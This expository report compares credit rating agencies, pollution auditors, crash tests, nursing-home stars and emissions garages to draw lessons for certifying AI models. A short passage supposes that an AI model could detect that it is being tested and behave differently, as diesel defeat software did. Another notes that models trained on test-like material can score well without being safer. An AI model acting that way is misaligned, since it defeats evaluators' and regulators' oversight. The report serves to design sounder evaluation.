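The full package appears to have been worth its cost in Gujarat. A rough estimate puts the gross cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants might have found ways to influence the auditors again, or the colleges might have started colluding with them.

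### Laboratory games

Rabanal and Rud (2018), in *Does Competition Affect Truth Telling?*, designed a laboratory game in which people played rating agencies, sellers and buyers. Each agency received a signal about the type of asset a seller held and could report it truthfully or not. The seller then offered the asset to a buyer, along with a report if the seller had requested one. Agencies were significantly less likely to misreport when they competed with each other.

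Another laboratory game combined advance payment with mandatory publication, the two rules that Bolton and colleagues recommend. It also penalized false ratings, so an agency that cared only about money would always have rated truthfully. Issuers had no reason to pay for such a rating, but they often did, and the agencies often gave them a false good grade in return. Issuers kept requesting ratings even when the penalties for false ones were higher.

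Even under these rules, people who deal with each other repeatedly may exchange favors. An AI evaluator that has worked with the same developer for years might grade it leniently without being promised extra money. Randomly assigning auditors in Gujarat made this kind of relationship harder to form.

Charging investors instead of issuers can bias ratings in another direction. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which investor clients' positions influenced participants' ratings. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who were presumably better able to spot an inaccurate rating. By the same logic, a business that already depends on an AI model might prefer a reassuring grade, while an insurer setting a premium might prefer a harsh one.

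The players in all these games have much less at stake than a real agency. They have no careers to protect, and a game cannot reproduce a reputation that takes decades to build. The games are therefore better at showing that a behavior can occur than at predicting how common it will be among professional certifiers.

### Why the evidence on competition conflicts

Rabanal and Rud found in a laboratory experiment that competition made ratings more honest, while Becker and Milbourn found that it made them less accurate. Xia's results are closer to Rabanal and Rud's. Becker and Milbourn also cite work by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, which found that insurers' ratings improved when S&P began competing with A.M. Best, previously the only rater in that market.

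Some of this disagreement may arise because the competitors wanted different customers. Fitch could attract issuers by being more generous, and its bond ratings were about 0.2 notches higher than those of Moody's and S&P. Egan-Jones did not compete for issuers' fees, but it could embarrass S&P by spotting a problem first. The number of existing competitors may also matter. A second rater lets investors compare ratings, while a third adds less information but may still put pressure on everyone's fees.

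Certifiers also have more reason to be accurate if clients quickly discover certification errors. Becker and Milbourn mention research showing that competition improves the work of stock analysts, whose income comes indirectly from investors and whose forecasts are soon tested. A bond may not mature until 10 or 20 years after its first rating, while players in a laboratory game can learn the outcome within minutes.

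AI evaluators that compete for developers' contracts look more like Fitch than like stock analysts, because developers choose them and years might pass before a missed danger causes visible harm. More competition among them could easily lower standards. An evaluator that took no money from developers and tested models after public release would be more like Egan-Jones. It might improve other evaluators' work even without winning any of their clients, but the evidence for this comes from natural experiments with serious weaknesses.

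### How a pollution reading differs from an AI safety judgment

Backchecks worked in Gujarat because a second team could visit the same chimney or water outlet, measure the same pollutant in the same way and compare the result with a legal limit. Some AI tests can be checked similarly. If an evaluator reports that a chatbot gave dangerous answers to 2% of a fixed set of prompts, another laboratory can run the same prompts on the same version of the chatbot. This requires the developer to keep that version available and both laboratories to judge answers by the same rules. Small differences might be due to chance, but a result of 20% would need an explanation.

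Many AI safety judgments are harder to check because they depend on how well someone searches for a problem. Suppose a model has a serious flaw, and any competent team has a 40% chance of finding it in the time available. Two teams searching independently will both miss it 36% of the time, and the backcheck will seem to confirm that the model is safe. They will disagree 48% of the time, even if both are honest. A payment scheme like the one in Gujarat would then penalize a team for finding a real flaw that the backcheck missed, or for missing one despite a reasonable effort.

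It is easier to confirm that a problem exists than to confirm that it does not. An evaluator that finds a way around a model's safeguards can write down the steps for someone else to try, so backchecks could catch invented findings. If evaluators had to submit their records, backchecks could also catch those that reported tests they never ran, which was the main problem in Gujarat. Backchecks would be much less useful against an evaluator that ran every required test but avoided looking where it expected to find problems.

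Surprise visits may also work less well with AI than they did in Gujarat, where a plant manager who did not know about a visit could not prepare for it. An AI model might detect a test from the questions, much as software in some diesel cars detected an emissions test and reduced pollution while it lasted. The evaluator and the backchecker could then get the same misleading result, and rewarding them for agreement would not help.

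Random assignment would be harder for AI evaluators too. In the first year of the trial, 42 audit firms worked in the sample, and most could do roughly the same job at any plant. Few organizations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and an expert on biological weapons may know little about cyberattacks. Evaluators may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when it takes a lot of work to learn about a client, although this gives auditor and client more time to become friendly.

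Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes the thing being inspected and sees whether the inspector reports the change. This might suit AI better than backchecks. A regulator could ask a developer to prepare several copies of a model, some with a hidden flaw the regulator had specified, and give them to evaluators without revealing which had the flaw. The regulator would know the right answer, so it could reward evaluators for finding the flaw instead of for agreeing with each other. The copies would have to be hard to tell from a real assignment, or evaluators would work harder on the ones they suspected were tests.

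## Reforms to rating agencies after the crisis and what they changed

In July 2010 the US Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which overhauled financial regulation and set new rules for credit rating agencies. The European Union passed its own rules between 2009 and 2013. These reforms addressed several suspected causes of inflated mortgage ratings, but issuers still choose and pay most agencies.

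| Reform | Fault it aimed at | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove ratings from federal rules (Dodd-Frank section 939A) | Rules made a high rating valuable even if it was wrong | Largely carried out, but state insurance rules still use ratings |
| Make lawsuits and penalties easier (section 933) | Careless ratings carried little legal risk | In force since July 2010 |
| Make agencies liable as experts (section 939G) | Careless ratings carried little legal risk | Agencies avoided it by withholding consent |
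| Have a board assign raters (section 939F) | Issuers chose their own raters | Studied but never adopted |
| Share issuers' data with rival agencies (SEC Rule 17g-5) | Rivals could not check a hired agency's work | In force, with few unsolicited ratings as a result |
| Examine agencies every year (section 932) | Agencies ignored their own methods | In force |
| Rotate agencies (EU) | Agencies grew close to repeat clients | In force for one kind of security, now rare |
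| Require two ratings (EU) | Investors relied on one opinion | In force for structured securities |
| Disclose preliminary ratings (EU) | Issuers hid unfavorable opinions | In force |

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act required federal agencies to stop relying on credit ratings in their regulations. If a rule no longer rewards a AAA rating, issuers have less reason to pay for one that carries no information.

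This reform did not apply to insurance because US states regulate insurers, coordinating through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Since 2004, the NAIC's staff have not had to analyze a bond that has a current rating from a registered agency. Instead, the NAIC converts the rating into its own grade, which helps determine how much capital an insurer must hold against the bond.

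There is some evidence that removing ratings from federal rules reduced demand for them. When S&P rates a company BBB-, the lowest investment-grade rating, and Moody's rates it one notch lower, a third rating, usually from Fitch, can determine whether the company's bonds count as investment grade. *The Game Changer* found that after the Act, companies near the investment-grade cutoff were less likely to seek a third rating, and that the third rating had much less effect on their borrowing costs. Some companies had apparently been buying Fitch's rating to satisfy a rule. But several parts of the Act took effect in these years, so the change may not be due to section 939A alone.

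Regulators have also found it hard to stop relying on ratings. When the Federal Reserve began buying corporate bonds during the 2020 pandemic, it used agency ratings to decide which bonds qualified. Mandel (2020) points this out in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a defense of the issuer-pays model for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank.

### Making agencies liable

Rating agencies used to defeat most lawsuits by arguing that ratings are opinions, which the US Constitution protects as free speech. Investors had to show that an agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded its accuracy. Section 933 of the Dodd-Frank Act made it enough to show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security properly (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015, *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*). The section also made it easier for the SEC to penalize agencies.

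In Section 939G, Congress went further and ended rating agencies' exemption from liability as experts. A company that sells bonds to the public files a registration statement with the SEC, and experts who agree to have their opinions included, such as accountants, are liable if those opinions are misleading. Once rating agencies faced the same liability, they refused to let issuers include their ratings in these statements.

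This caused little trouble for ordinary corporate bonds, because companies could leave the ratings out and investors could find them elsewhere. But SEC rules required issuers of many asset-backed securities to state the ratings in these documents. Issuers could not comply without the agencies' consent, and the market for new asset-backed securities froze. The SEC then let issuers omit the ratings, which in effect suspended section 939G for structured securities, the products whose ratings had failed most badly.

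### Lower corporate ratings, but not clearly better ones

Investors may sue an agency for rating a bond too high, but rarely for rating one too low. The threat of lawsuits could therefore make agencies either investigate more carefully or lower their ratings as a precaution.

Dimitrov and colleagues found more evidence of precaution. They compared 18,606 announcements about US corporate bond ratings from January 2006 to July 2010 with 8,019 from the following two years. They adjusted for companies' finances and found that the odds of a speculative rating (below BBB-) were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before. A bond with a 40% chance of a speculative rating before the Act would have about a 44% chance after it.

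Investors reacted less to downgrades after the Act, though they should have reacted more if agencies had simply become more accurate. Bond prices fell by an average of 0.65% after a downgrade, compared with 1.02% before the Act, and stock prices fell by 1.25%, compared with 2.46%. Bond investors' reactions to upgrades did not change.

The Act's effects were strongest in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Becker and Milbourn had found that Moody's and S&P inflated their ratings least in those industries, where they had more future profit to protect. If the Act had worked by curbing inflation, it should have lowered ratings most where Fitch had a large share.

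These results depend heavily on the adjustments for companies' finances. In the raw data, the average rating rose after the Act, from BB+ to BBB-, because companies were recovering from the recession. Dimitrov and colleagues concluded that ratings should have risen more. The recession is a less likely explanation because they found no similar change around the 2001 recession in industries where Fitch was weak, and because the effects grew as the Act became more certain to pass.

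Their measure of "false warnings" is less convincing. It counts every speculative rating on a bond that did not default within a year, and the odds of one were 1.84 times as high after the Act. But a BB rating does not predict default within a year, and most bonds rated BB survive that long. The measure therefore partly reflects the fall in ratings itself, although the result held when the researchers looked only at ratings of B+ or below and allowed two years for a default. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year, so the study could not show whether more caution prevented agencies from rating bonds too highly before they defaulted.

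Downgrades may also have become less informative because the Act ended an exemption that had let companies share confidential information with rating agencies without telling the public. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating* (2017), companies then shared less bad news with the agencies, and downgrades came later. Investors would react less to a downgrade if they already knew about the problem.

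*Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2022) found that ratings became more informative for some bonds after the Dodd-Frank Act, depending on the bonds' complexity. But *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) found that the Act harmed some borrowers. Companies with low ratings cut their borrowing and investment compared with similar unrated companies, apparently because they feared another downgrade.

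None of this research shows how the Act affected structured securities. Dimitrov and colleagues excluded these securities because the market for them had changed too much after 2008 for a fair comparison. Many of the SEC's detailed rules were also unfinished when their sample ended, so the study mainly measured the effect of the threat of lawsuits and penalties.

### The plan to assign raters

Senator Al Franken proposed the most direct limit on issuers' choice of rater. Under his amendment, a board made up mostly of investors would have assigned an agency to give each new structured security its first rating. Issuers would still have paid and could have bought additional ratings, but they could no longer have avoided strict agencies altogether.

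The Senate approved the amendment in May 2010. The final Act replaced it with section 939F, which required the SEC to study the idea and let it decide whether such a system was needed. The SEC asked for public comments in 2011 and reported to Congress in December 2012, but it has never created the board. One of its advisory committees reconsidered how agencies are paid in 2019 and 2020, but issuers continued to pay for ratings.

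Mandel gives the main objections. An agency that gets the same work however well it performs has little reason to improve its analysis. Someone must also decide which agencies qualify for the list. It can take a whole economic cycle for defaults to reveal a bad agency, while a simple test of staffing and published methods might let weak ones in. And if a government body controls the list, agencies may hesitate to downgrade the government's debt.

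The first objection is weaker if the board checks agencies' work and pays more for accuracy, as researchers did with randomly assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat. But the researchers could recheck a pollution reading within weeks. The board would need some early sign that a bond rating was inaccurate, such as an independent analyst's review, and that analyst could make the same mistakes as the agency.

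### Sharing data and examining agencies

Under SEC Rule 17g-5, an issuer of structured securities must put the information it gives the rating agency it hires on a password-protected website for other registered agencies. Those agencies could then publish unsolicited ratings and expose the hired agency's rating if it was lenient. An agency that uses the data for ten or more securities in a year must rate at least a tenth of them.

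Agencies have issued few unsolicited ratings since then. The rule made data easier to obtain, but somebody still had to pay for the analysis. An agency that published a critical unsolicited rating could also annoy an issuer whose next deal it hoped to rate. AI evaluators with free access to a model would have the same two problems unless someone funded their work.

The Act also requires the SEC to examine every registered agency each year and publish a summary of its findings. The 2013 examinations found that one large agency and five smaller ones had not followed their own rating methods, according to Carrier Management (2013). Four smaller agencies had not kept their analysts separate from their sales staff. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Credit Ratings Exam Report Details Compliance Snafus* (2018) reports that procedures had improved five years later, but that examiners still found agencies departing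 from their own criteria.

The examinations can therefore catch the kind of unexplained override that Griffin and Tang found in CDO ratings. They are less useful against a method that is lenient by design, because the SEC is not allowed to regulate the substance of ratings. The 2013 summary did not name the agencies at fault, so investors could not tell from it whose ratings to trust less.

### How S&P won back lost business

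The reforms were already in place when S&P eased its standards for "fusion" securities, which are commercial mortgage securities that combine loans on large and small properties. In July 2011, after investors asked about its methods, S&P found that it had been using conflicting calculations. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a $1.5 billion Goldman Sachs deal. For more than a year afterward, issuers did not hire it to rate fusion securities.

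Baghai and Becker (2020), in *Reputations and credit ratings*, used this episode to study how an agency behaves when it needs to win back clients. They compared S&P's ratings with Moody's and Fitch's ratings of the same securities, so differences in the securities' quality cannot explain the results. According to their 2016 draft, the three agencies did not disagree about any slice of a fusion deal between January 2008 and July 2011. S&P published new criteria in September 2012, and issuers began hiring it again. After that, its ratings averaged about 0.1 notches higher than its rivals', or 0.2 to 0.25 notches higher excluding slices that everyone rated AAA.

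Relative to its rivals, S&P became more generous only on commercial mortgage securities that were part of large deals or came from large issuers, where it had the most business to gain. A general change in its view of commercial property is therefore unlikely to explain the shift.

Relative to its rivals, S&P's share of fusion deals recovered by about 28 percentage points, roughly halfway to its old level. Higher ratings may have helped, but Baghai and Becker could not rule out lower fees or better contract terms. The average difference in ratings was also small, much smaller than the gap between ratings and reality on mortgage CDOs before the crisis.

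In January 2015 the SEC barred S&P from rating fusion securities for a year and collected about $58 million to settle charges that included misleading investors about its methods. Two states collected another $19 million. The new supervision system did lead to a penalty, but more than two years after S&P had returned to the market.

S&P's behavior does not necessarily mean that the whole market became more lenient. Chu and Rysman (2019), in *Competition and Strategic Incentives in the Market for Credit Ratings*, estimated that agencies distorted commercial mortgage ratings in issuers' favor before the crisis, and that the distortion decreased afterward. The crisis itself could have caused the decrease by making investors more skeptical.

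Issuers could also still shop for ratings. According to Baghai and Becker, an issuer privately shows a planned deal to several agencies, learns roughly how much protection each would require for a given rating, and then decides which agencies to hire.

### Europe's rules on choice and disclosure

The EU tried to restrict this kind of choice more directly. Its agencies must disclose every security an issuer submits to them for initial review or a preliminary rating, whether or not the issuer hires them. This resembles Sangiorgi and Spatt's remedy for rating shopping. The rule works only if investors read the disclosures and issuers cannot get a useful hint about the likely rating through an informal conversation.

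Since 2013 an issuer that wants a rating for a structured security in the EU must hire at least two agencies. A second opinion may expose an error, but the issuer picks both agencies. The rule would also have changed little before the crisis, when most structured securities already had two or three ratings.

The EU's rotation rule lets an agency rate re-securitizations (securities built from other structured securities) from the same issuer for at most four years, after which it must stop for a period. An agency that will lose the client anyway has less reason to please it, but may also have less reason to learn about the client's business. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger because few issuers created re-securitizations after the crisis, and the EU has banned most of them since 2019.

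### Ratings that the public cannot see

Private credit has revived the argument about lenient rating agencies. In private credit, companies borrow directly from investment funds and other lenders instead of selling bonds to the public. Insurers buy many of these loans and often obtain a private letter rating, which the agency shows only to its client and a few others. An insurer can use this rating to reduce the capital it must hold, because the NAIC accepts private ratings as well as public ones.

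Private letter ratings rose from 25% of the ratings filings the NAIC reviewed in 2023 to 42% in 2024, according to *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) by the Structured Finance Association, an industry group. The association also cites a January 2025 SEC staff report that described agencies expanding into this business, and SEC figures showing that small and mid-sized agencies issue more than 80% of insurers' private ratings. The SEC published its latest staff report in April 2026.

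In 2024 the NAIC published a comparison of private ratings with its own staff's grades. It examined 109 securities that had switched from a staff grade to a private letter rating during 2023. About 97% received a higher grade after the switch, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Private Asset Graders Might Be Easy Graders* (2024). The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* gives the average differences:

| Agencies | Average notches above the NAIC staff's grade |
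|---|---|
| Small | 3.01 |
| Large | 1.90 |
| All | 2.74 |

Fitch used these figures in a report warning about ratings inflation at smaller agencies. Kroll Bond Rating Agency (KBRA), a smaller rival, objected that the NAIC had withdrawn its own report and had looked at only 109 of 8,152 privately rated securities. Fitch replied that studies published in 2022 had reached similar conclusions. Both agencies have a commercial interest in whether smaller agencies are seen as inflating ratings.

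The way securities entered the sample is a bigger problem than its size. A random sample of 109 would be large enough to detect a difference of almost three notches. But an insurer has little reason to replace a staff grade with a lower private rating. Even if the agencies and the NAIC's staff were equally strict on average, the securities that switched would mostly be those an agency happened to rate higher. This could explain why nearly all the grades went up. It explains less well why small agencies' grades rose one notch more than large agencies', though small agencies may have rated different kinds of loans. The comparison also cannot show whether the agencies were too lenient or the NAIC's staff too harsh.

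Loan losses would be better evidence. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reports research finding that private ratings systematically understate risk. Critics responded that the strongest effects came from loans below investment grade, and that converting differences in losses into rating notches required doubtful assumptions.

KBRA (2026) offered a different defense, reporting that its private and public ratings had almost identical stability scores, 96.1% and 96%. But stability is a poor test for inflation, because a loan rating that is three notches too high is still perfectly stable if the agency never corrects it.

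### What regulators did about private ratings

Since January 2024, according to the NAIC, insurers have had to file a report explaining each private letter rating, with some exceptions. Later that year the NAIC gave its staff the power to challenge individual ratings. Under its published procedure, staff may ask for a rating to lose its exemption only if it differs from their own assessment by at least three notches. The average difference in the NAIC's own sample would fall just short of that threshold. An agency could therefore be two notches too generous without risking a formal challenge.

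The proposal to let the NAIC override ratings influenced the market before it became a rule. In 2023 the investment bank Piper Sandler complained that a growing number of insurers had stopped buying some securities rated by KBRA or Egan-Jones because the NAIC might override the ratings, according to Carrier Management (2023). The NAIC planned to start using the power in January 2026 but delayed it, according to KBRA. The system was ready for use by mid-2026, according to NAIC minutes. The NAIC was also working on a way to assess the agencies themselves, a goal that SFA (2026) supported.

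Egan-Jones shows how much an agency's business can change. Researchers had studied it as an investor-paid agency whose coverage seemed to make S&P more careful. It now also sells private ratings to those who request them. *Kreditvärdering växer snabbt under boomen* (Stenlund, 2026) reports that it issued more than 3,200 of these in 2025 with about 25 analysts. That is roughly one rating per analyst every two working days, though some loans may need much less work than others.

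Late in 2025, an insurance company requested so many ratings from Egan-Jones that it was about to provide more than 10% of the agency's revenue. SEC rules forbid an agency from rating a client that large. Egan-Jones asked for an exemption, which the SEC refused in March 2026. Egan-Jones had known about the limit since 2007, and in a 2022 settlement the SEC found that it had willfully broken the same rule. Egan-Jones neither admitted nor denied those findings. The SEC also argued that a large client's influence is more dangerous when ratings are private, because outsiders cannot spot a suspicious rating.

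On the same day, the SEC questioned whether Egan-Jones had the money and management to produce ratings "with integrity". The agency had lost its registration to rate government debt and asset-backed securities in 2013 and had applied to regain it. The SEC turned down the application in August 2026. Egan-Jones said its work for clients would continue and pointed to its early warnings about Enron and Lehman Brothers.

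The insurer in this case appears to have been an investor, not a borrower. An insurer wants accurate information about the loans it buys, but it may also want them rated highly so that it can hold less capital. Making investors pay for ratings would not remove that second motive.

### Why issuers still pay

No country has tested random assignment of rating agencies across its bond market, and neither the US nor the EU has required investors to pay for ratings. Supporters of either reform therefore have no example of a bond market where it worked, while large agencies can cite decades of fairly reliable corporate ratings under the existing system.

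Investors are also unlikely to volunteer. Mandel notes that the funds and insurers that own most bonds can often do their own analysis, and that there are fewer of them than issuers. They want high ratings for bonds they already own, but they would like cautious ratings for bonds they are about to buy, because cautious ratings lower the price.

Banning issuer-paid ratings might also weaken managers' incentives. Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that the incentive benefit of these ratings in their model extends to debt, because they can make the cost of refinancing depend more on what managers do. Nobody has measured whether this benefit outweighs the harm from inflated ratings.

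Regulators have sometimes helped the issuer-pays model spread because they wanted more competition. After the crisis, KBRA and Morningstar each took over a small agency that had sold ratings to subscribers, and both wanted to start charging issuers. They told the SEC that the 10% limit on revenue from one client would make it hard for them to compete with the large agencies. The SEC granted them temporary exemptions in 2011 and 2012 and extended each one twice, reasoning that more competition would improve the quality of ratings.

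## Safety grades for cars, care homes and food

Safety grades often rise over time, and researchers cannot tell why from the average alone. The products may have become safer, the companies being graded may have supplied flattering data, or a tester may have passed weak products to keep its customers. To distinguish real improvement from inflation, researchers need a second measurement that the companies could not influence or did not prepare for, such as a different crash test or hospital billing records.

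### Crash tests that cars outgrew

The US road safety agency, NHTSA, has crash-tested new cars since the late 1970s and rates them from one to five stars. Carmakers neither choose the tester nor pay it. NHTSA spent $7.7 million on 85 crash tests and 36 rollover tests in the 2004 budget year, according to Automotive Fleet. The ratings still climbed. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, 30% of the 1979 models tested earned four or five stars for protecting the driver in a frontal crash, compared with 88% of 2003 models. In NHTSA's 2004 front and side tests, the share was over 95%, according to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005).

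Much of this improvement was real. NHTSA based its frontal ratings on the forces on a dummy's head and chest, so a carmaker could earn more stars only by reducing those forces. The number of lives this saved is harder to establish. US road deaths fell from 1.75 per 100 million miles in 1993 to 1.48 in 2003, but the government also credited seat belts and a drop in drunk driving.

The ratings became less useful as cars improved. Buyers could see little difference between models, and a carmaker that already had five stars gained nothing from further work. New rules were also due to raise the speed of the frontal test every car must pass by 5 miles per hour by September 2007, matching the speed NHTSA had used for its star ratings.

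The side ratings had a more serious problem. NHTSA hit each car with a barrier about the size and weight of a compact car, and it left head injuries out of the rating. NHTSA estimated that nearly 60% of the people killed in serious side crashes in 2002 had brain injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, used a taller barrier that resembled an SUV. It rated 27 vehicles "Poor", its lowest grade, but NHTSA had given 21 of them four or five stars.

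NHTSA's ratings were accurate for the crash it tested, but that crash had become less typical as SUVs, pickups and minivans grew to about 37% of vehicles on the road. Experts also told GAO that carmakers had stiffened large vehicles to improve their scores, which may have made those vehicles more dangerous to smaller cars. A better score did not guarantee more safety outside the test, and the same is true of AI models trained on material that resembles their tests.

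### Resetting the EU energy label

Energy labels do not measure safety, but they show that products can crowd into the top grades again after a regulator resets the scale. In 2010 the EU replaced its A-to-G scale for appliances with one that ran from A+++ to D. Almost all products soon had at least an A, according to *European Union Re-scales Energy Label* by CLASP, a nonprofit that promotes efficient appliances. CLASP also found that "A+++" motivated buyers less than a plain "A" had. Europe Direct's *New EU energy labels applicable from 1 March 2021* reports that over 90% of products had an A+ or better by February 2021.

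The EU brought back the A-to-G scale for several products in March 2021. The European Commission explained that a fridge's grade could change from A+++ to C without the fridge using more energy. Regulators planned to leave class A empty at first and expected most models to need at least ten years to reach it. But the European Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) found that 90% of registered washing machine models had reached class A within six years. Electronic displays improved more slowly than expected, and a quarter of models were in G, the lowest class.

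It is unclear how much of the washing machines' rise is real, because manufacturers mostly declare their own energy classes. National authorities tested 265 products from six other groups, including tumble driers and water heaters, and 43% had energy performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance. The authorities had targeted products they suspected, so the overall rate is probably lower. But EU countries have recorded only 3,147 in-depth inspections since 2017, while the product database holds about two million models.

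Rescaling is also slow. The first revised labels took four to five years to prepare, and by June 2026 the EU had revised only six of 15 labels. BEUC's *The New Energy Label Back to the A-G Scale!* (2017) explains that the EU should rescale a label again once 30% of products are in class A, or half are in A or B. Washing machines look well past that point, but the database does not include sales, so regulators usually need other data before deciding whether to rescale.

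AI models improve much faster than washing machines, so an AI certifier could not wait five years to revise its scale. It could grade models relative to current competitors, or raise the standard often and print the test version next to each grade. Old and new grades would still be hard to compare unless the certifier ran both tests on some of the same models. EU energy grades from before and after the scale changed are rarely comparable, because the test methods often changed too.

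### Nursing homes that grade themselves

In 2008 CMS, the agency that runs the US public health insurance program Medicare, began giving nursing homes one to five stars, according to KFF's *Reading the Stars*. CMS starts with the results of an independent inspection, then adjusts the rating for staffing and for measures of residents' health. Both adjustments rely on data from the homes themselves, according to Brookings (2016). The ratings affect the homes' income. Brookings cites research that one-star homes' market share fell by 8% after the ratings came out, while five-star homes' share rose by more than 6%.

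Nursing homes' ratings on the self-reported measures kept rising, but other evidence on quality was mixed. According to GAO's *Nursing Home Quality* (2015), inspectors found 41% fewer serious deficiencies per home in 2014 than in 2005, but complaints per home rose 21%. GAO could not tell whether these trends reflected changes in care or problems with the data. For example, complaints may have risen because care got worse or only because complaining became easier.

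In *Five star ratings for sub par service*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal looked for inflation by comparing homes' self-reported measures with inspections and complaints. A home with three stars from inspectors could reach five stars overall through its own data. If the two extra stars reflected better care, the home should have had fewer complaints than other homes with three-star inspections. But the number of complaints was similar among homes with the same inspection result and differed considerably among homes with the same overall rating, according to NIHCM (2017). McKnight's reports that the researchers estimated 6% to 12.5% of homes were likely inflating their data.

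This is good evidence that the extra stars had little to do with the problems people complain about. It is weaker evidence of fraud, because a home could have improved in ways residents did not notice. Complaints can also trigger inspections, so the two measures are not completely independent.

Hospital records provide a more direct check on what nursing homes report. When a resident goes to the hospital after a serious fall, the home must report the fall to CMS, and the hospital separately bills Medicare. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) matched the two sets of records for the year to June 2023. Its report, *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025), found that homes had not reported 18,369 of 42,236 such falls.

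Homes with the lowest published fall rates had failed to report almost two-thirds of these falls, compared with about a third at homes with the highest rates. Part of this gap arises because underreporting itself lowers a home's published rate. If two homes each have 100 residents, six of whom have serious falls, and one home reports only two of its six, its published rate will be 2% instead of 6%. A family comparing the homes would think the one that underreported was three times as safe.

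But five-star homes left out 45% of falls and one-star homes 43%, so unreported falls do not explain why some homes have five stars and others have one. The fall rate is also only one of 15 quality measures in the rating. The inspector general did not investigate why homes left falls out, so some omissions may have been careless rather than deliberate.

The Covid pandemic raised further doubts about the ratings. *Nursing home data blemishes the ratings*, a New York Times investigation that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reprinted, found that residents of five-star homes were roughly as likely to die of Covid as residents of one-star homes. This is weaker evidence about everyday care, since death rates also depended on how widely the virus was spreading nearby.

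CMS has tried to fix the ratings several times. In February 2015 it changed the system to address some concerns about self-reported data. Congress had also told it to collect staffing hours from payroll records, which are harder to falsify. GAO found in 2015 that CMS had begun auditing the homes' health data but had no clear plan to continue. CMS has since set up a program to audit medical records, covering data from October 2024 onward, and intends to add hospital claims to its measure of falls. The HHS inspector general listed both of its recommendations as still open in 2026.

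An AI grade that relied on developers to report their own safety incidents would have the same weakness. A developer that looked hard for incidents and reported them all could get a worse grade than one that did neither. A certifier would need to check the reports against some other record, such as complaints from business customers or insurance claims.

### Garages that need the driver's business

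In New York State, drivers choose which licensed garage tests their car's emissions. The state fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete on price. Most of them also do repairs, which are worth far more than the test fee. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 and found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year.

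Stations passed more cars when they had more competitors within 0.2 miles, even after the researchers accounted for each car's model, age, mileage and neighborhood. About 700 of every 10,000 cars failed. The table shows how many more would pass for each additional station nearby.

| Tests | Extra passes per 10,000 tests |
|---|---|
| All cars | 9 |
| Cars from 1996–2000 | 25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
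| Non-luxury cars | 11 |
| Luxury cars | No clear effect |
| At established stations | 7 |
| At stations open for a year or less | 29 |

The difference between older and newer cars suggests how stations cheated. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets several indicators, which show "ready" again only after substantial driving. The rules allowed two unready indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so this worked more often on older cars. If competition had encouraged better repairs rather than cheating, it should have helped newer cars too.

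Bennett and colleagues also studied 442 stations that test only their owner's vehicles, such as a police department's. These stations have no outside customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when more stations operated nearby. This makes it unlikely that nearby stations were merely teaching each other how to get cars through the test. Competition did not clearly help owners of luxury cars, possibly because they are less likely to switch stations.

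These results are stronger evidence that stations cater to customers than a high pass rate would be, because leniency increased where customers could more easily leave. They do not measure total cheating, since even a station with no rival within 0.2 miles may worry about losing customers to one a mile away. Bennett and colleagues cite studies from California, Mexico and New York which estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail pass fraudulently, far more than one extra competitor could explain.

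Competition seems to have had almost no effect on newer cars, although their owners still chose and paid the tester. Newer cars differ in other ways, but this suggests that making a test harder to manipulate can limit the harm from customer pressure. Such tests might therefore improve an AI certification scheme even if developers continued to pay for them.

Competition need not corrupt testers. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) finds that markets with many small firms can avoid misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specializing, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. An evaluator might feel worse about passing an AI model that could help someone build a weapon than a mechanic feels about passing a car that pollutes too much.

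### A "superior" score before a deadly outbreak

On July 25, 2011, an auditor spent about four hours at Jensen Farms' cantaloupe packing plant in Colorado and scored it 96%, or "superior". Late that summer, melons from the plant caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection. By January 2012, 146 people had fallen ill and 30 had died, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Report on the Investigation of the Outbreak of Listeria monocytogenes in Cantaloupe* (2012).

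Large retailers required their growers to get an outside audit. One retailer had supplied a list of about ten acceptable auditors, and Jensen Farms chose and hired Primus Labs from that list. Primus then subcontracted the audit to a smaller firm, Bio Food Safety.

The auditor recorded three "major deficiencies", including a lack of hot water for washing hands. He also wrote on the front page that the plant did not add an antimicrobial solution, such as chlorine, to its wash water. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) later called this omission a probable cause of the contamination. The omission did not lower the score, because Primus deducted points only for breaking FDA regulations, and the FDA had issued only guidance on processing melons.

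Retailers may have considered little beyond the grade. Executives at the farm's distributor could not recall a buyer ever asking a grower with a passing audit to fix something.

The auditors' advice may also have contributed to the problem. In 2010 Bio Food Safety's president, who had previously done consulting work for the farm, audited the plant and gave it 95%. The owners told investigators that he then suggested replacing a machine that used recirculated water to cool the melons. They bought equipment that had previously processed potatoes, and the FDA named this equipment as another probable cause of the outbreak. The president said he did not remember whether he had given any advice.

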